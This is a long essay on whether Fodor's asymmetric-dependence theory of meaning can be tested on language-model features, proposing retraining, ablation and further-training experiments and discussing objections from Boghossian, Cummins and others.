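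Reducing a subject without eliminating it brings a different risk. Li and colleagues also trained a tiny network that had to represent 12 features using lists of only four numbers, so the features' directions had to overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1. With *N* features and *M* numbers, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)] or more, which is about 0.43 in this case. In the trained networks, common features had an entanglement of around 0.8. Rare features had a higher entanglement, which fell towards that of the common features as the rare features' share of the training data grew.

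If the same is true of larger models, deleting most of the dog passages may push the dog direction closer to its neighbours. The greater overlap might then make the feature fire on wolves or foxes, so the tester would have created a new link while trying to break another.

The share of a subject in the corpus may also affect how cleanly a tester can intervene on it later. When Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxicity, weak steering reduced the toxicity of generated text from 41 to 36 (out of 100) in the C4 model, and from 50 to 16 in a model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data. It worsened the prediction of ordinary text equally in both. This suggests that interventions will do less unintended damage when the model has read a lot about their subject.

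### Controls and cost

Two models trained on different text will differ in many ways that have nothing to do with dogs. Some of the difference comes from the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and other random choices in training. Li and colleagues trained every mixture twice, with different seeds. In a test of the dog feature, the altered models should share the original's seed so that they start from the same weights. The tester should also replace each deleted passage with another, so that the remaining passages come at the same points in training as they did for the original.

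Even with the same seed, small changes in the text can change the course of training. The tester therefore needs a few models trained on the unaltered corpus with other seeds, to see how much the fox link varies with the seed alone.

A tester who removes the dog passages can either let the total amount of text change or replace them with other text. Li and colleagues let the total change. They held the clean text constant, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain their results, but their corpora grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Replacing the dog passages keeps the total constant but trains the model on more text about something else, so the replacements should come from a wide range of subjects.

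Another control is to remove an unrelated subject, such as sailing, that takes up as much of the corpus as dogs do. If fox passages activate the feature 30 per cent of the time in the original model, 5 per cent in a model trained without dog text and 7 per cent in one trained without sailing text, the loss of the fox link has little to do with dogs.

These tests take a lot of compute. Each of Li and colleagues' models took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 192 processor-hours. Suppose a tester trains models of the same size on the original corpus and on corpora without dogs, without foxes, without sailing, and with dogs and foxes separated. With three seeds for each corpus, that makes 15 models and up to 2,880 processor-hours, not counting the training of autoencoders. The tester also has to match features across the models, with the problems that crosscoders bring. Larger models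 would take far more compute, so a tester would probably have to work with small ones.

### Separating subjects that occur together

In the invented example, the feature fired on foxes 150 times, and 110 of those firings came from passages that also mentioned hounds. To find out whether this pairing caused the feature to fire on foxes, a tester can train a model on a corpus where foxes and dogs are as common as before but never appear in the same passage.

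In the clearest experiments of this kind, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent would have earned the same training rewards whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, just as an interpretability researcher would record the same firings whether a feature meant *dog* or *dog or fox*.

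They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could also handle coins placed anywhere in a level if they had trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth.

How much separation is needed differs from case to case. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, then widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the location until the area was quite large. So a tester who separates dogs from foxes in a few passages and sees no change can't conclude that the pairing was irrelevant.

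Scores can mislead here as well. In a later run, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still got it in 59.13 per cent of levels where its position was random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving to the right, past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its output is a single number, which makes it more like a feature than the agent's movements are. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just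 before it. From the same training levels, the part of the agent that chose its moves had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so a tester can't work out what a feature responds to from the training data alone.

Separation shows what training would have produced under different conditions. If a model trained on separated text has a feature that fires on dogs and never on foxes, this suggests that the original feature's link to foxes came from the hounds. In that case, it may never have been a link from foxes *as such*, the only kind that Fodor's second condition covers. But this doesn't show that the original feature means *dog*, just as training a new agent with some coins placed at random, and finding that it pursues coins, doesn't show that the original agent was pursuing them.

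### Training a finished model further

Further training avoids some of these problems because it starts with the network whose feature we want to understand. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) used it to measure how much a concept, such as a person's gender, affects a classifier built on the language model BERT. They continued training BERT on its usual task of filling in missing words and added two more tasks. In one, a classifier tried to read a person's gender from BERT's activations, and training adjusted BERT to make the classifier fail. In the other, a classifier tried to read the person's race, and training adjusted BERT to help it succeed. The second task was meant to keep information about race from disappearing along with gender.

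They then compared the predictions of two mood classifiers, one built on the original BERT and one on the altered BERT. Their sentences came from templates, so they could check the result by rewriting each sentence about a man to be about a woman and measuring how much the prediction changed. They did the same for race. They also tried an erasure method that repeatedly finds and removes the directions a probe uses. The table shows the average change in the classifier's probabilities.

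| Concept and data | Rewritten sentences | Further training | Repeated erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no correlation with mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong correlation with mood | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, no correlation with mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong correlation with mood | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Further training came much closer to the true effect than erasure did. Feder and colleagues suggest that erasure overestimated the effects because it did nothing to protect other concepts. After further training, a new classifier could identify gender only slightly better than by chance, and accuracy on the protected concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Feder and colleagues warn that such checks show only what a classifier can extract, and that the training may have damaged concepts they didn't check. They also trained a copy of BERT on the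 same text without the forgetting task, and a tester could use such a copy to measure the effects of the extra training alone.

If a tester of Fodor's theory uses the protection task to preserve the fox link while undoing the dog link, the fox link will probably survive because the tester protected it. The tester should protect only things that aren't in question, such as the model's handling of horses and ships. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trained proxy models to imitate how another model behaves on texts and on altered versions of them. A tester could use imitation to protect unrelated behavior by training the altered model to match the original's predictions on all text that mentions neither dogs nor foxes.

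Another problem is that gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the result. In the invented network with S, D and F, this spreads the reduction over two weights. That kind of change made foxes seem to depend on dogs only because foxes activated the feature more weakly. If D's weight matched F's at 0.4, both animals would start at a total of 1.1, and silencing either would leave the other at about 1.05. So before training begins, the tester should choose dog and fox passages that activate the feature equally strongly.

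### How a link arose and how it stands now

All three designs change a model's training history, whereas Fodor's theory concerns whether one link depends on another at a given time. A link can depend on another to form and then not depend on it at all, as Fodor recognised in 1987 when he discussed Pavlov's dogs.

A removal experiment on a dog conditioned to salivate at a bell would lead us to conclude that salivation means *food*. A dog that hears the bell but never gets food with it doesn't learn to salivate at the bell, while a dog that gets food but never hears the bell still salivates at food. The bell link therefore depends on the food link and not the reverse, which is the pattern Fodor requires. To avoid this conclusion, he also requires that breaking the food link would break the bell link at once. In a dog that has already learned about the bell, an injury that stopped food from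 producing saliva might well leave the bell link intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that salivation isn't a thought and couldn't be false.

A language model could have a similar history. Suppose that mentions of foxes came to activate the dog feature because hunting stories included both animals, but by the end of training they activate it through a separate mechanism. A model trained without text about dogs would lack the fox link, but cutting the dog link in the finished network would leave the fox link intact. On Fodor's theory, only the second result bears on whether the fox link depends on the dog link.

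*Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, contrasts Fodor's synchronic dependencies with Dretske's "genetic account", which explains content by how a system acquired its functions. Removal and separation are better tests of a theory like Dretske's.

*Covariance II* describes a harder case for Fodor, in which Broomhilda practises on shrews so that she can catch a mouse for her tribe's potion. While she is learning, her symbol's link to shrews and its link to mice depend on each other. Cummins therefore says the theory would have to give the symbol the meaning *shrew or mouse*, although he thinks it means *mouse*.

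Fodor replies that Broomhilda's present dispositions make the mouse link primary, however she learned it. But she wouldn't recognise a mouse, and presumably anything that looks like the shrews she practised on now sets off her symbol. Her present dispositions favour mice only if we include her knowledge that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. If the medicine woman, the only person who knows how to make the potion, told Broomhilda that she had caught a shrew, Broomhilda would presumably go back out to look for a mouse.

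Cummins considers the reply that this knowledge makes her symbol complex, so the theory doesn't apply to it. He answers that one could tell a similar story about almost any symbol, even one for the colour puce. For a network, the nearest equivalent is to test whether the feature stops firing on mentions of the animal after a vet identifies it as a fox. This requires no retraining.

### Could a retrained model be the closest one?

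A defender of retraining can answer that the synchronic condition specifies when the dependence has to hold but leaves open how we may find out about it. Fodor's claim is about what would happen if a link failed, so we need the closest case in which it fails. It isn't obvious that this case is a network with four of its components missing.

Descriptions of how the fox link might fail usually involve learning too. Cummins, presenting Fodor's side, imagines that "I could learn to distinguish shrews from mice", so that shrews stop triggering the symbol. Further training can teach a network that distinction. A tester who only deletes components is testing something rather different from what Fodor seems to have had in mind.

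Whether the retrained model is closer to the original depends on what we compare. If we compare weights, the network with four missing components is far closer, since everything else is identical. If we compare behaviour, a model trained without text about dogs may be closer, because it was trained on as much text about horses as the original, while removing components may have damaged the handling of animals in general. Further training falls between removing components and retraining. It changes many weights, but usually only slightly, and it doesn't require training again from scratch.

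A tester might try to settle the matter by counting the training steps needed to break each link while keeping the other, so in this version it is legitimate to protect the other link. Suppose it takes 300 steps to stop foxes from firing the feature while dogs still do, and 900 steps to do the reverse. By Fodor's 1991 test, which compares the sizes of two such changes, the fox link depends on the dog link.

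Boghossian's objection to Fodor's comparison of H2O with XYZ applies here too. Fodor assumed that making H2O perfectly recognisable would take as much change as making XYZ perfectly recognisable, so the difference in people's intentions would determine which world was closer. Boghossian imagines that a tiny change to the tissue in our nostrils would let us smell XYZ, whereas nothing so simple would make H2O recognisable. The world where people call only XYZ "water" might then be physically closer. Counting changes in intention as large would restore Fodor's answer, but it would assume the kind of fact the theory is supposed to explain.

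Similarly, the network might need only 300 steps to exclude foxes because passages about them contain distinctive words, such as "vixen" and "earth". If a tester replaced those words throughout the passages, excluding foxes might take 1,200 steps, and the result would reverse. The number of steps depends partly on how easy each animal is to recognise, which may be unrelated to what the feature means.

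### The actual-history condition

Fodor's fourth condition is that a symbol means X only if Xs have caused some of its tokenings. Without this condition, the theory allows two symbols to differ in meaning only if there are possible circumstances in which one would occur and the other wouldn't. Boghossian calls this a form of verificationism, the view that a difference in meaning requires a difference that somebody could detect. To avoid it, Fodor proposed in 1990 to "let the actual histories of tokenings count too".

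This condition makes a language model's training corpus relevant, but it gives no reason to retrain the model. The condition is met if a dog has ever helped cause the feature to fire, so one report of a real dog is enough if it made the feature fire. A tester can look for such reports in the corpus and run them through versions of the model saved during training. Passages that users give to the finished model also count.

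Oddly, a feature in a model trained without dogs could come to meet the condition for *dog* with no change to the model's weights. Suppose the feature fires reliably on new passages about dogs, but no dog has ever caused it to fire, so it doesn't yet meet the condition. When the tester enters a true story about a neighbour's terrier, the feature fires and the condition is met.

The condition also rules out Cummins's answer about Broomhilda. She has never met a mouse, so if Fodor's theory requires that she has, her symbol can't mean *mouse*, whichever link depends on the other.

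One of Boghossian's objections is that the condition requires every symbol for something that doesn't exist to be complex, and he can find no independent argument for that. Without the condition, the theory could explain how a simple symbol means *unicorn*, because there can be a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any. The difficulty is more pressing for language models because they are trained on so much fiction. A feature that fires on unicorns in English, French and Japanese might look just as simple as the dog feature, but Fodor's theory could give it the meaning *unicorn* only by treating it as a compound of other features.

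Boghossian also objects that the condition doesn't remove the verificationism. Fodor conceded that the theory remained "just a soupcon verificationist", because a thinker must still be able to tell X from anything else that has actually caused the symbol. Boghossian replies that if a symbol can mean X even when the thinker can't tell X from a distant look-alike, it is hard to see why a nearby look-alike should matter.

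He illustrates this with ABC, an imaginary substance that people could tell from water only in gravity so strong that it would kill them. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to say "water", and the condition excludes it. But if there are traces of ABC in our lakes, it occasionally causes someone to say "water", and the condition no longer excludes it. Since nobody could tell the two apart, the theory then gives "water" the meaning *H2O or ABC*. Boghossian thinks ABC would just be an impurity, like fool's gold in a sample of gold.

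Something similar probably happens in any large corpus. Some people who write about a dog they saw at dusk in fact saw a coyote, and their passages read exactly like those of people who saw dogs. Coyotes have then helped to fire the feature. No intervention on the network can separate the two kinds of passage, and the tester can't find the coyote passages to remove them from the training data. A defender of Fodor could reply that coyotes don't cause these firings *as such*, because the writer would have written the same words about a dog. But a writer who did see a dog would also have written the same words about a coyote, so the defender needs some other reason to favour dogs.

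### A design for the dog feature

A complete experiment would use a small model with a public corpus and saved versions from its training. The tester first fixes the feature and its threshold and writes new passages about dogs, foxes without hounds, "hot dog" and toasters. The passages about dogs and foxes should activate the feature equally strongly. The tester then makes these models:

| Model | Starting point | What changes |
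|---|---|---|
| Reruns | New seeds | Nothing but the seed |
| No dogs | Original seed | Other text replaces passages about dogs |
| No foxes | Original seed | Other text replaces passages about foxes |
| Separated | Original seed | Dogs and foxes never share a passage |
| No sailing | Original seed | Other text replaces passages about sailing |
| Dog link undone | Finished model | Further training silences the feature on dogs |
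| Fox link undone | Finished model | Further training silences the feature on foxes |
| Extra training only | Finished model | Further training with no link to undo |

The tester should also train models on each altered corpus with a few extra seeds and compare them with the reruns. Models trained further from the finished network are used to test present dependence, and their results should agree with those of the cuts in the frozen network. If they disagree, the tester should report both, because the two methods break the link in different ways.

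Suppose that undoing the fox link leaves the dog firings intact. The remaining question is what happens to foxes without dogs, and the answer may differ between the finished model and the ones trained from scratch:

| | No-dogs model lacks the fox link | No-dogs model has the fox link |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the dog link also stops foxes | Foxes depend on dogs now, and did during learning | Foxes depend on dogs now, though another model learned them separately |
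| Undoing the dog link leaves foxes | Foxes once depended on dogs but no longer do | Foxes don't depend on dogs now and didn't need them during learning |

On Fodor's theory, both results in the top row are consistent with the feature meaning *dog*. The right-hand one shows only that a model, like a person, can learn about foxes in more than one way, so it is not a counterexample. Both results in the bottom row favour *dog or fox* on his theory. The left-hand one is analogous to Pavlov's bell, and a theory that bases content on history might still favour *dog* there.

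If the no-dogs model has no feature with effects similar to those of the original feature, it belongs in neither column, and the tester can draw conclusions only from the finished model. If the model without sailing has also lost the fox link, the no-dogs result is not evidence about dogs in particular.

"Hot dog" needs a version of the no-dogs corpus that removes the animals and keeps the food, so that "dog" appears almost entirely in talk of sausages, buns and baseball games. If a matching feature still fires on "hot dog" in a model trained on that text, the "hot dog" link can arise without the animal. To find out whether that link depends on the animal in the original model, the tester has to undo the dog link using passages that describe dogs without the word. Training on passages that contain "dog" would probably stop the feature from firing on the word itself, and so on "hot dog", whether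 or not the "hot dog" link depended on dogs.

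## What a positive or a negative result shows

After the tester breaks each link and scores the others, four outcomes are possible. One link may depend on the other but not the reverse, each may fail when the other is broken, each may survive when the other is broken, or the findings may differ between methods. Fodor's theory supports a different conclusion in each case, usually a weaker one than a label like "the dog feature" suggests.

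### From a pattern to a meaning

If the feature's firing on foxes depends on its firing on dogs and not the reverse, condition 2 holds for foxes. It also has to hold for "hot dog" and everything else that actually fires the feature, and a positive result for foxes is little evidence that it does. *Robustness without asymmetry*, a critique of Fodor's theory, argues that the disjunction problem is a cluster of related problems, and that nobody should assume without argument that they share one solution.

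The tester's list of causes will probably lack some rare ones. If one kind of passage accounts for one firing in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 firings has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 3,000 firings reduces that chance to 5 per cent.

A verdict that a symbol means *dog* also implies that foxes are not part of its meaning. Boghossian explains why a theory has to establish both what the meaning includes and what it excludes. If a rule identified only causes that certainly belong to a symbol's meaning, we wouldn't know whether we had found them all, so we wouldn't know what the symbol means.

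The fullest version of the theory doesn't settle whether a feature that fires only on dogs means *dog*. In *Double Disjunctivitis*, Mariano lists a condition that Fodor included in 1990, that things other than dogs must actually cause some tokens of the symbol. Fodor wrote that asymmetric dependence "engenders content only if it produces robustness". So a tester can't establish that a feature means *dog* by raising the threshold until it fires only on dogs.

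If breaking the feature's link to dogs also breaks its link to foxes, and vice versa, neither *dog* nor *fox* meets condition 2. *Dog or fox* fails it too, for the same reason as *jade*. But both animals may activate the feature because of something they share, such as a pointed muzzle, which the tester can try as the next candidate.

Independent links are harder to interpret. Cummins takes independence as the mark of an "or" meaning, but it isn't obvious that Fodor's conditions yield one. That depends on when the combined law, that dogs or foxes fire the feature, counts as broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that when the fox link depends on the dog link, the combined law depends on the dog law but not the reverse, because dogs alone could still set off the symbol after the combined law had failed. This assumes that the combined law breaks as soon as either animal stops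 firing the feature. On that assumption, if the links are independent, the combined law depends on each animal's own law, neither of which depends on the other, and the theory gives the feature no meaning.

Suppose instead that the combined law holds as long as either animal still fires the feature. If the dog and fox links are independent, the theory then assigns the feature the content *dog or fox*, because breaking the combined law breaks both links, while breaking one link leaves the combined law in place. But if the fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link, the theory cannot choose between *dog* and *dog or fox*. Breaking the dog link also breaks the fox link and therefore the combined law, and breaking the combined law breaks the dog link. Fodor's followers could deny that there is any law about dogs-or-foxes as such. This restores *dog* in the asymmetric case, but independent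 links again give the feature no content.

If the result changes with the method, the tester should find out why. If removing the same component gives different results on different passages, the sample may be too small. But when removing one component always shows dependence and removing another always shows independence, testing more passages won't help. On Fodor's theory, the answer then depends on which break is closest to the actual network. Until philosophers agree on how to measure closeness, the tester should report that the feature's meaning is undecided, not that it means *dog or fox*.

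### When a feature fails the conditions

Fodor offers only sufficient conditions for meaning, so a feature that fails them may still mean *dog*. Causal theorists have good reasons not to claim that their conditions are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that abstract functions such as addition and negation don't cause anything, so symbols for them must get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their relations to other symbols. It also discusses an argument by Buras (2009) about thoughts that refer to themselves, such as "This thought is realized in brain tissue". Nothing causes itself, so the causes of such a thought can't be what makes it about itself.

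A language model probably has features that raise the same difficulty. A feature that fired on all kinds of denials might be a good candidate for meaning *not*, but no test of dependence could show this, because negation doesn't cause anyone to write anything. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a more surprising case. According to the encyclopedia, laws relate properties, so no law connects a symbol with an individual thing. If that is right, the bridge feature fails condition 1, even though it responds to text about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. A defender could appeal to a law about the property of being the Golden Gate Bridge, but that would make the notion of a law very broad.

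Failures would matter more if they were widespread. If only six of 400 tested features met the conditions, the theory would give those six a meaning and leave the other 394 unexplained. Fodor held that his critics should consider only cases in which the conditions are met. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this restriction and argues that we have to ask whether the laws governing actual symbols show the dependence. A trained network is an actual case, and an unusually easy one to inspect. Widespread failures wouldn't refute the claim that the conditions are sufficient, but they would suggest that something else gives most features their meaning.

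To refute the claim, we would need a feature that meets the conditions for *dog* but doesn't mean *dog*. The test checks only the conditions, so evidence that the feature means something else would have to come from elsewhere. Suppose a feature passes, but ablating it doesn't change anything the model writes about dogs and makes the model worse at choosing between "who" and "which". A critic would say that the feature marks creatures that people treat as persons. A follower of Fodor would answer that only what makes the feature fire matters to its meaning, and the experiment alone can't settle which of them is right.

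Some things may meet Fodor's conditions too easily. Seager (1993), in *Fodor's Theory of Content*, argued that the theory must pick the right cause of a symbol without implying that everything with a cause has a meaning, and that it does neither. A doorbell rings when its button is pressed, and a branch in the wind makes it ring only by pressing the button. Disconnecting the button stops the branch from ringing the bell, but trimming the tree doesn't stop the button from working. Short circuits aside, the ringing meets the core conditions for meaning *the button is pressed*. Few people would say that the doorbell thinks about its button, though Fodor could reply that the theory covers only symbols in a language of thought.

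### The circularity objection

Critics have also asked why the dependence should exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the objection, a tokening of a person's symbol is some neurochemical event that many things should be able to produce independently of dogs, so Fodor needs to explain why foxes can produce it only because dogs can. Answering that the symbol means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs explains the dependence by the meaning, when Fodor wanted to explain the meaning by the dependence. The encyclopedia cites papers by Seager, by Adams and Aizawa, and by Wallis and Gibson that raise the objection. Putnam's point in *A Theory of Reference*, that Fodor can't choose the relevant worlds by what a word refers to in them, is a version of it.

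I think we can use a trained network to answer part of this objection. In the invented network, dogs switch on a component S directly and foxes switch it on only through a component R. The weights explain why the fox link depends on the dog link, and the training history might explain the weights. Early in training, the network processed a lot of text about dogs and formed a route from that text to S. Many of the later fox passages compared foxes with dogs, and connecting R to the existing route reduced the prediction error faster than forming a separate one. This explanation refers to the architecture, the data and the training objective, but not to what the feature means. It is invented, and real features may have no such structure, but it describes one kind of mechanism that could produce the dependence, which is what the critics asked for.

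Ned Block's objection to Fodor is also easier to answer for a network. Mariano reports that Block considered the bare sound or spelling "cow", which could have meant *tree*. In that case trees would prompt it and cows wouldn't, so its other causes don't depend on its link to cows. Fodor replied that the dependence holds only if all else is equal, and that Block had broken the cow link and separately added a link from trees. A cut in a frozen network meets Fodor's requirement almost literally, because it removes a connection without adding one.

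Mariano finds this reply inadequate because independent links already exist in the actual world. Someone might say "cow" when they see a tree because they remember a tree with the word carved in its bark. The kennel link in the earlier network was of this kind.

Fodor's theory faces another difficulty if the network learned from text. According to the encyclopedia, the dependencies must not be a product or by-product of meaning. But the network's fox link depends on its dog link because people wrote that foxes resemble small dogs, and they wrote this partly because of what they meant by "fox" and "dog". This isn't circular, since the writers' words and the feature are different symbols. However, the explanation of the feature's meaning relies on the writers' meanings, and the critics can ask their original question about the writers. A network that learned only by filling in missing patches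 of unlabelled photographs would be a cleaner test, because the patterns in photographs come from light, not from what anyone meant.

Showing that dependence can arise without meaning gives critics an objection, however. A tester could generate two families of random patterns, call them wugs and daxes, and train a tiny network on them so that daxes come to fire one of its units only through the route that wugs use. Meaning clearly didn't produce that dependence, so a critic may wonder why the dependence should give the unit a meaning. A follower of Fodor would have to say that the unit means *wug* and that its responses to daxes are mistakes. Anyone who agrees with Voltolini that asymmetric dependence can exist without meaning would treat the unit as a counterexample.

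### The tester's labels

The tester's choices may depend on meaning even if the network's dependencies do not. The tester sorts passages into ones about dogs and ones about foxes, which takes an understanding of English. Fodor's conditions allow this because they refer to dogs, and the tester uses a judgement about the text only to find out where dogs were involved. A tester who wants to avoid this judgement could use records that a dog is known to have caused, such as a vet's notes on each animal treated.

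How the tester divides up the causes is a greater concern. A zoologist might sort the firings into those caused by canids, the family that contains dogs and foxes, and those caused by everything else. In the sample of 1,000 firings, canids would account for 950 and "hot dog" for 50. If the "hot dog" firings depended on the canid firings and not the reverse, the zoologist would report that the feature means *canid* without having compared dogs with foxes. The tester can fix this by dividing each successful candidate into narrower kinds and testing again.

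Putnam suggests that the word "cause" is a problem because what we call the cause depends on our interests. When a man who has eaten badly for years and refused to exercise has a heart attack, we may say that his habits caused it or that his high blood pressure did. One tester may likewise say that dogs caused a feature to fire, and another that the writer's fondness for dogs did. The tester can avoid this problem within the network by listing every component whose removal stops the firing, but somebody has to decide which contributing factors outside the network to count.

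Mariano argues that the choice of symbol also reintroduces meaning. Horses cause tokens of "horse", but they also cause tokens of "cow" when people mistake them for cows. A theorist who simply declares that "horse" is the relevant word has imposed the answer. Mariano considers a second dependence condition, on which horses cause tokens of "cow" only because they cause tokens of "horse". He rejects it with the case of Mary, who has a rare neurological disease that stops her from producing "horse" but not "cow".

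A passage about a dog probably activates dozens of features, so a tester could raise the same question. I think it is less serious here, because the tester can run the experiment on all of them. If two features meet the conditions for *dog*, both mean *dog* on Fodor's theory, much as English has both "dog" and "hound". Mariano finds such redundancy intolerable, but I see no reason a network shouldn't contain it.

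### A state in which only dogs fire the feature

Each test so far has broken one link at a time. Boghossian argues that this isn't enough, and a small network shows why. Suppose a feature fires when either of two components, F and H, is on. F responds to a furry, four-legged look and H to the word "dog". Fox passages switch on F, "hot dog" switches on H, and dog passages switch on both.

| Component removed | Dog passages | Fox passages | "Hot dog" |
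|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| F | Fire | Silent | Fire |
| H | Fire | Fire | Silent |
| F and H | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Only removing both components breaks the dog link, and this also breaks the other two links. Under the strict rule, then, the links from foxes and from "hot dog" both depend on the dog link, which depends on neither. The feature therefore meets the rule for *dog*, even though dogs have no special connection with it. They activate it because they share a look with foxes and a word with "hot dog".

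Boghossian considers a symbol with the same pattern. P and Q cause it in some nearby worlds, P and R cause it in others, and P is not the only cause in any of them. He argues that this wouldn't single out P as the meaning, because a compound property that requires P together with either Q or R would fit the pattern equally well. To exclude such cases, Fodor needs a world in which P is the only cause. On this reading, a symbol means P if P is its only cause in the closest world where it has just one.

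But Fodor had criticised Dretske and others for relying on a special situation of this kind. Boghossian calls theories that do so "type 1" theories, and he therefore calls Fodor's account "a type 1 theory in disguise". Fodor replied that his rivals' situations have to be possible under the actual laws, whereas the worlds in his own theory break some of those laws. Boghossian grants the difference but thinks his objections apply either way.

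A tester should therefore break all the other links together and check that dogs still fire the feature. The network with F and H fails this check. The network in which foxes reach S through R passes it, because removing R leaves dogs as the only cause.

### Context in place of background beliefs

Such a state is difficult to specify because of people's other beliefs. Boghossian argued, using the example of the magpie and the currawong, that no finite description could exclude every belief that might let something other than a magpie cause a thought about magpies.

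Boghossian adds that even if somebody described the right situation by luck, nobody could confirm it. We would have to establish, in terms that don't mention what any belief is about, that none of the misleading beliefs was present. To do that, we would need to know what a brain must be like to have each belief. Fodor's theory offers only sufficient conditions for having a belief, not necessary ones, so we could never be sure that a belief was absent.

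In a language model, the preceding text can serve as a background belief, as it did in the letter about "the lodger". If a story opens with a witch turning the family's dog into a teapot, the sentence "the teapot scratched at the door" three paragraphs later may well activate the dog feature.

The tester can check whether links of this kind depend on the dog link. If the opening takes effect through the network's ordinary response to the word "dog", cutting the dog link should also stop the feature from firing on the teapot. The tester can break the teapot link alone by stopping the attention layers from carrying information from the opening to the later sentence, and the feature should then still fire on ordinary dog passages. Links created by context in this way are therefore good candidates for the asymmetry that Fodor hoped to find when one thought sets off another.

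A tester can also exclude all such contexts at once, without listing them or saying what they mean, by presenting each sentence with nothing before it. A person's beliefs can't be excluded this way. But the weights still hold what training stored in them, including any association between kennels and dogs. Nobody can yet read the weights as a list of beliefs, so Boghossian's point about confirmation still applies to them.

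### Subjects that the corpus describes alike

Boghossian's objection about ABC, an imaginary substance that people can't tell from water, relies on an account of natural-kind words that he takes from Saul Kripke and Putnam. On this account, a word like "gold" names the kind that most local samples belong to, even if a few of them are something else. If the samples are of two kinds, as jade is either jadeite or nephrite, we are inclined to say that the word covers both. If they are a complete mixture, the word refers to nothing.

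The same three cases can arise in a corpus. Suppose that until 1950 naturalists took two species of moth for one, gave them a single name and described them in the same words, and that a model has read only books from before that date. Passages about the two species are then identical strings, so every intervention affects them equally, and the tester will always find that breaking either link breaks the other. If 98 per cent of the moths the naturalists saw belonged to one species, then on the Kripke–Putnam account the name means that species and the other is an impurity. If the split was even, the name covers both, and if there were thirty species, it probably names none. The interventions would give the same results in all three cases, because the cases differ only in facts outside the text.

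Philosophers disagree about what Fodor's theory implies when two indistinguishable kinds cause the same symbol. Boghossian concludes that the symbol would mean both kinds together, because he looks for the closest world where the symbol has the fewest causes, and both kinds still cause it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the symbol for jade would mean neither of the two minerals called jade, nor jade itself. The encyclopedia applies condition 2 to each mineral and then to jade, and finds mutual dependence every time.

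Suppose instead that the naturalists had two names and wrote about both species in exactly the same way. The tester could cut the vocabulary entry for one name and leave the other, so the links would be independent near the input. If the two routes merged in a later layer, any cut from that layer on would break both links. The network would distinguish the two species only by name.

No corpus can separate some possible contents. For example, every passage about a dog is also about the dog's undetached parts. W. V. Quine made examples of this kind famous. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked whether theories like Fodor's had failed, and Frances Egan replied that their causal relations hold between a mental state and cows, but equally between that state and "undetached cow parts". Dan Ryder answered in the same discussion that the most natural causal explanations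 mention whole objects. He was defending theories based on function, but a follower of Fodor could also use his reply, by denying that there are separate laws about undetached parts.

### What other theories would make of the same data

Robert Rupert's Best Test theory assigns a referent without requiring interventions. It covers only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and only primitive terms whose application the thinker hasn't fixed by intention. Such a term refers to the kind whose members set it off in the highest proportion of the thinker's encounters with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this using one thinker's encounters with three kinds. K1 set off the term in four of six encounters, K2 in three of three, and K3 in one of four. The term refers to K2, although K1 set it off more often in total.

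This verdict could easily change. If the thinker met two more members of K2 and neither set off the symbol, the rate for K2 would fall to three in five, below K1's four in six, and the symbol would refer to K1, even if nothing about how the symbol works had changed.

Applying the theory to the dog feature requires knowing how many passages of each kind the network read, as well as how many fired the feature. Suppose the 1,000 firings came from these passages:

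| Passages | Number read | Firings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Foxes | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| "Hot dog" | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Under the Best Test theory, the feature would mean *fox*, provided that the phrase "hot dog" isn't a natural kind. According to the encyclopedia, sentences may count as linguistic natural kinds, and if phrases do too, the feature would mean the phrase "hot dog". The encyclopedia also describes a similar difficulty. If a child has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but seldom seen a pig, the question may set off the child's pig symbol more reliably than pigs do.

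The network might have the dependencies that Fodor requires for *dog*, while fox passages fire the feature at a higher rate only because so many of them mention hounds. The two theories would then assign the feature different contents. Rupert's theory is easier to apply, since the tester only has to count and doesn't have to decide how to break a link. But it relies on a history of actual encounters, and a model's encounters depend on which texts its engineers collected.

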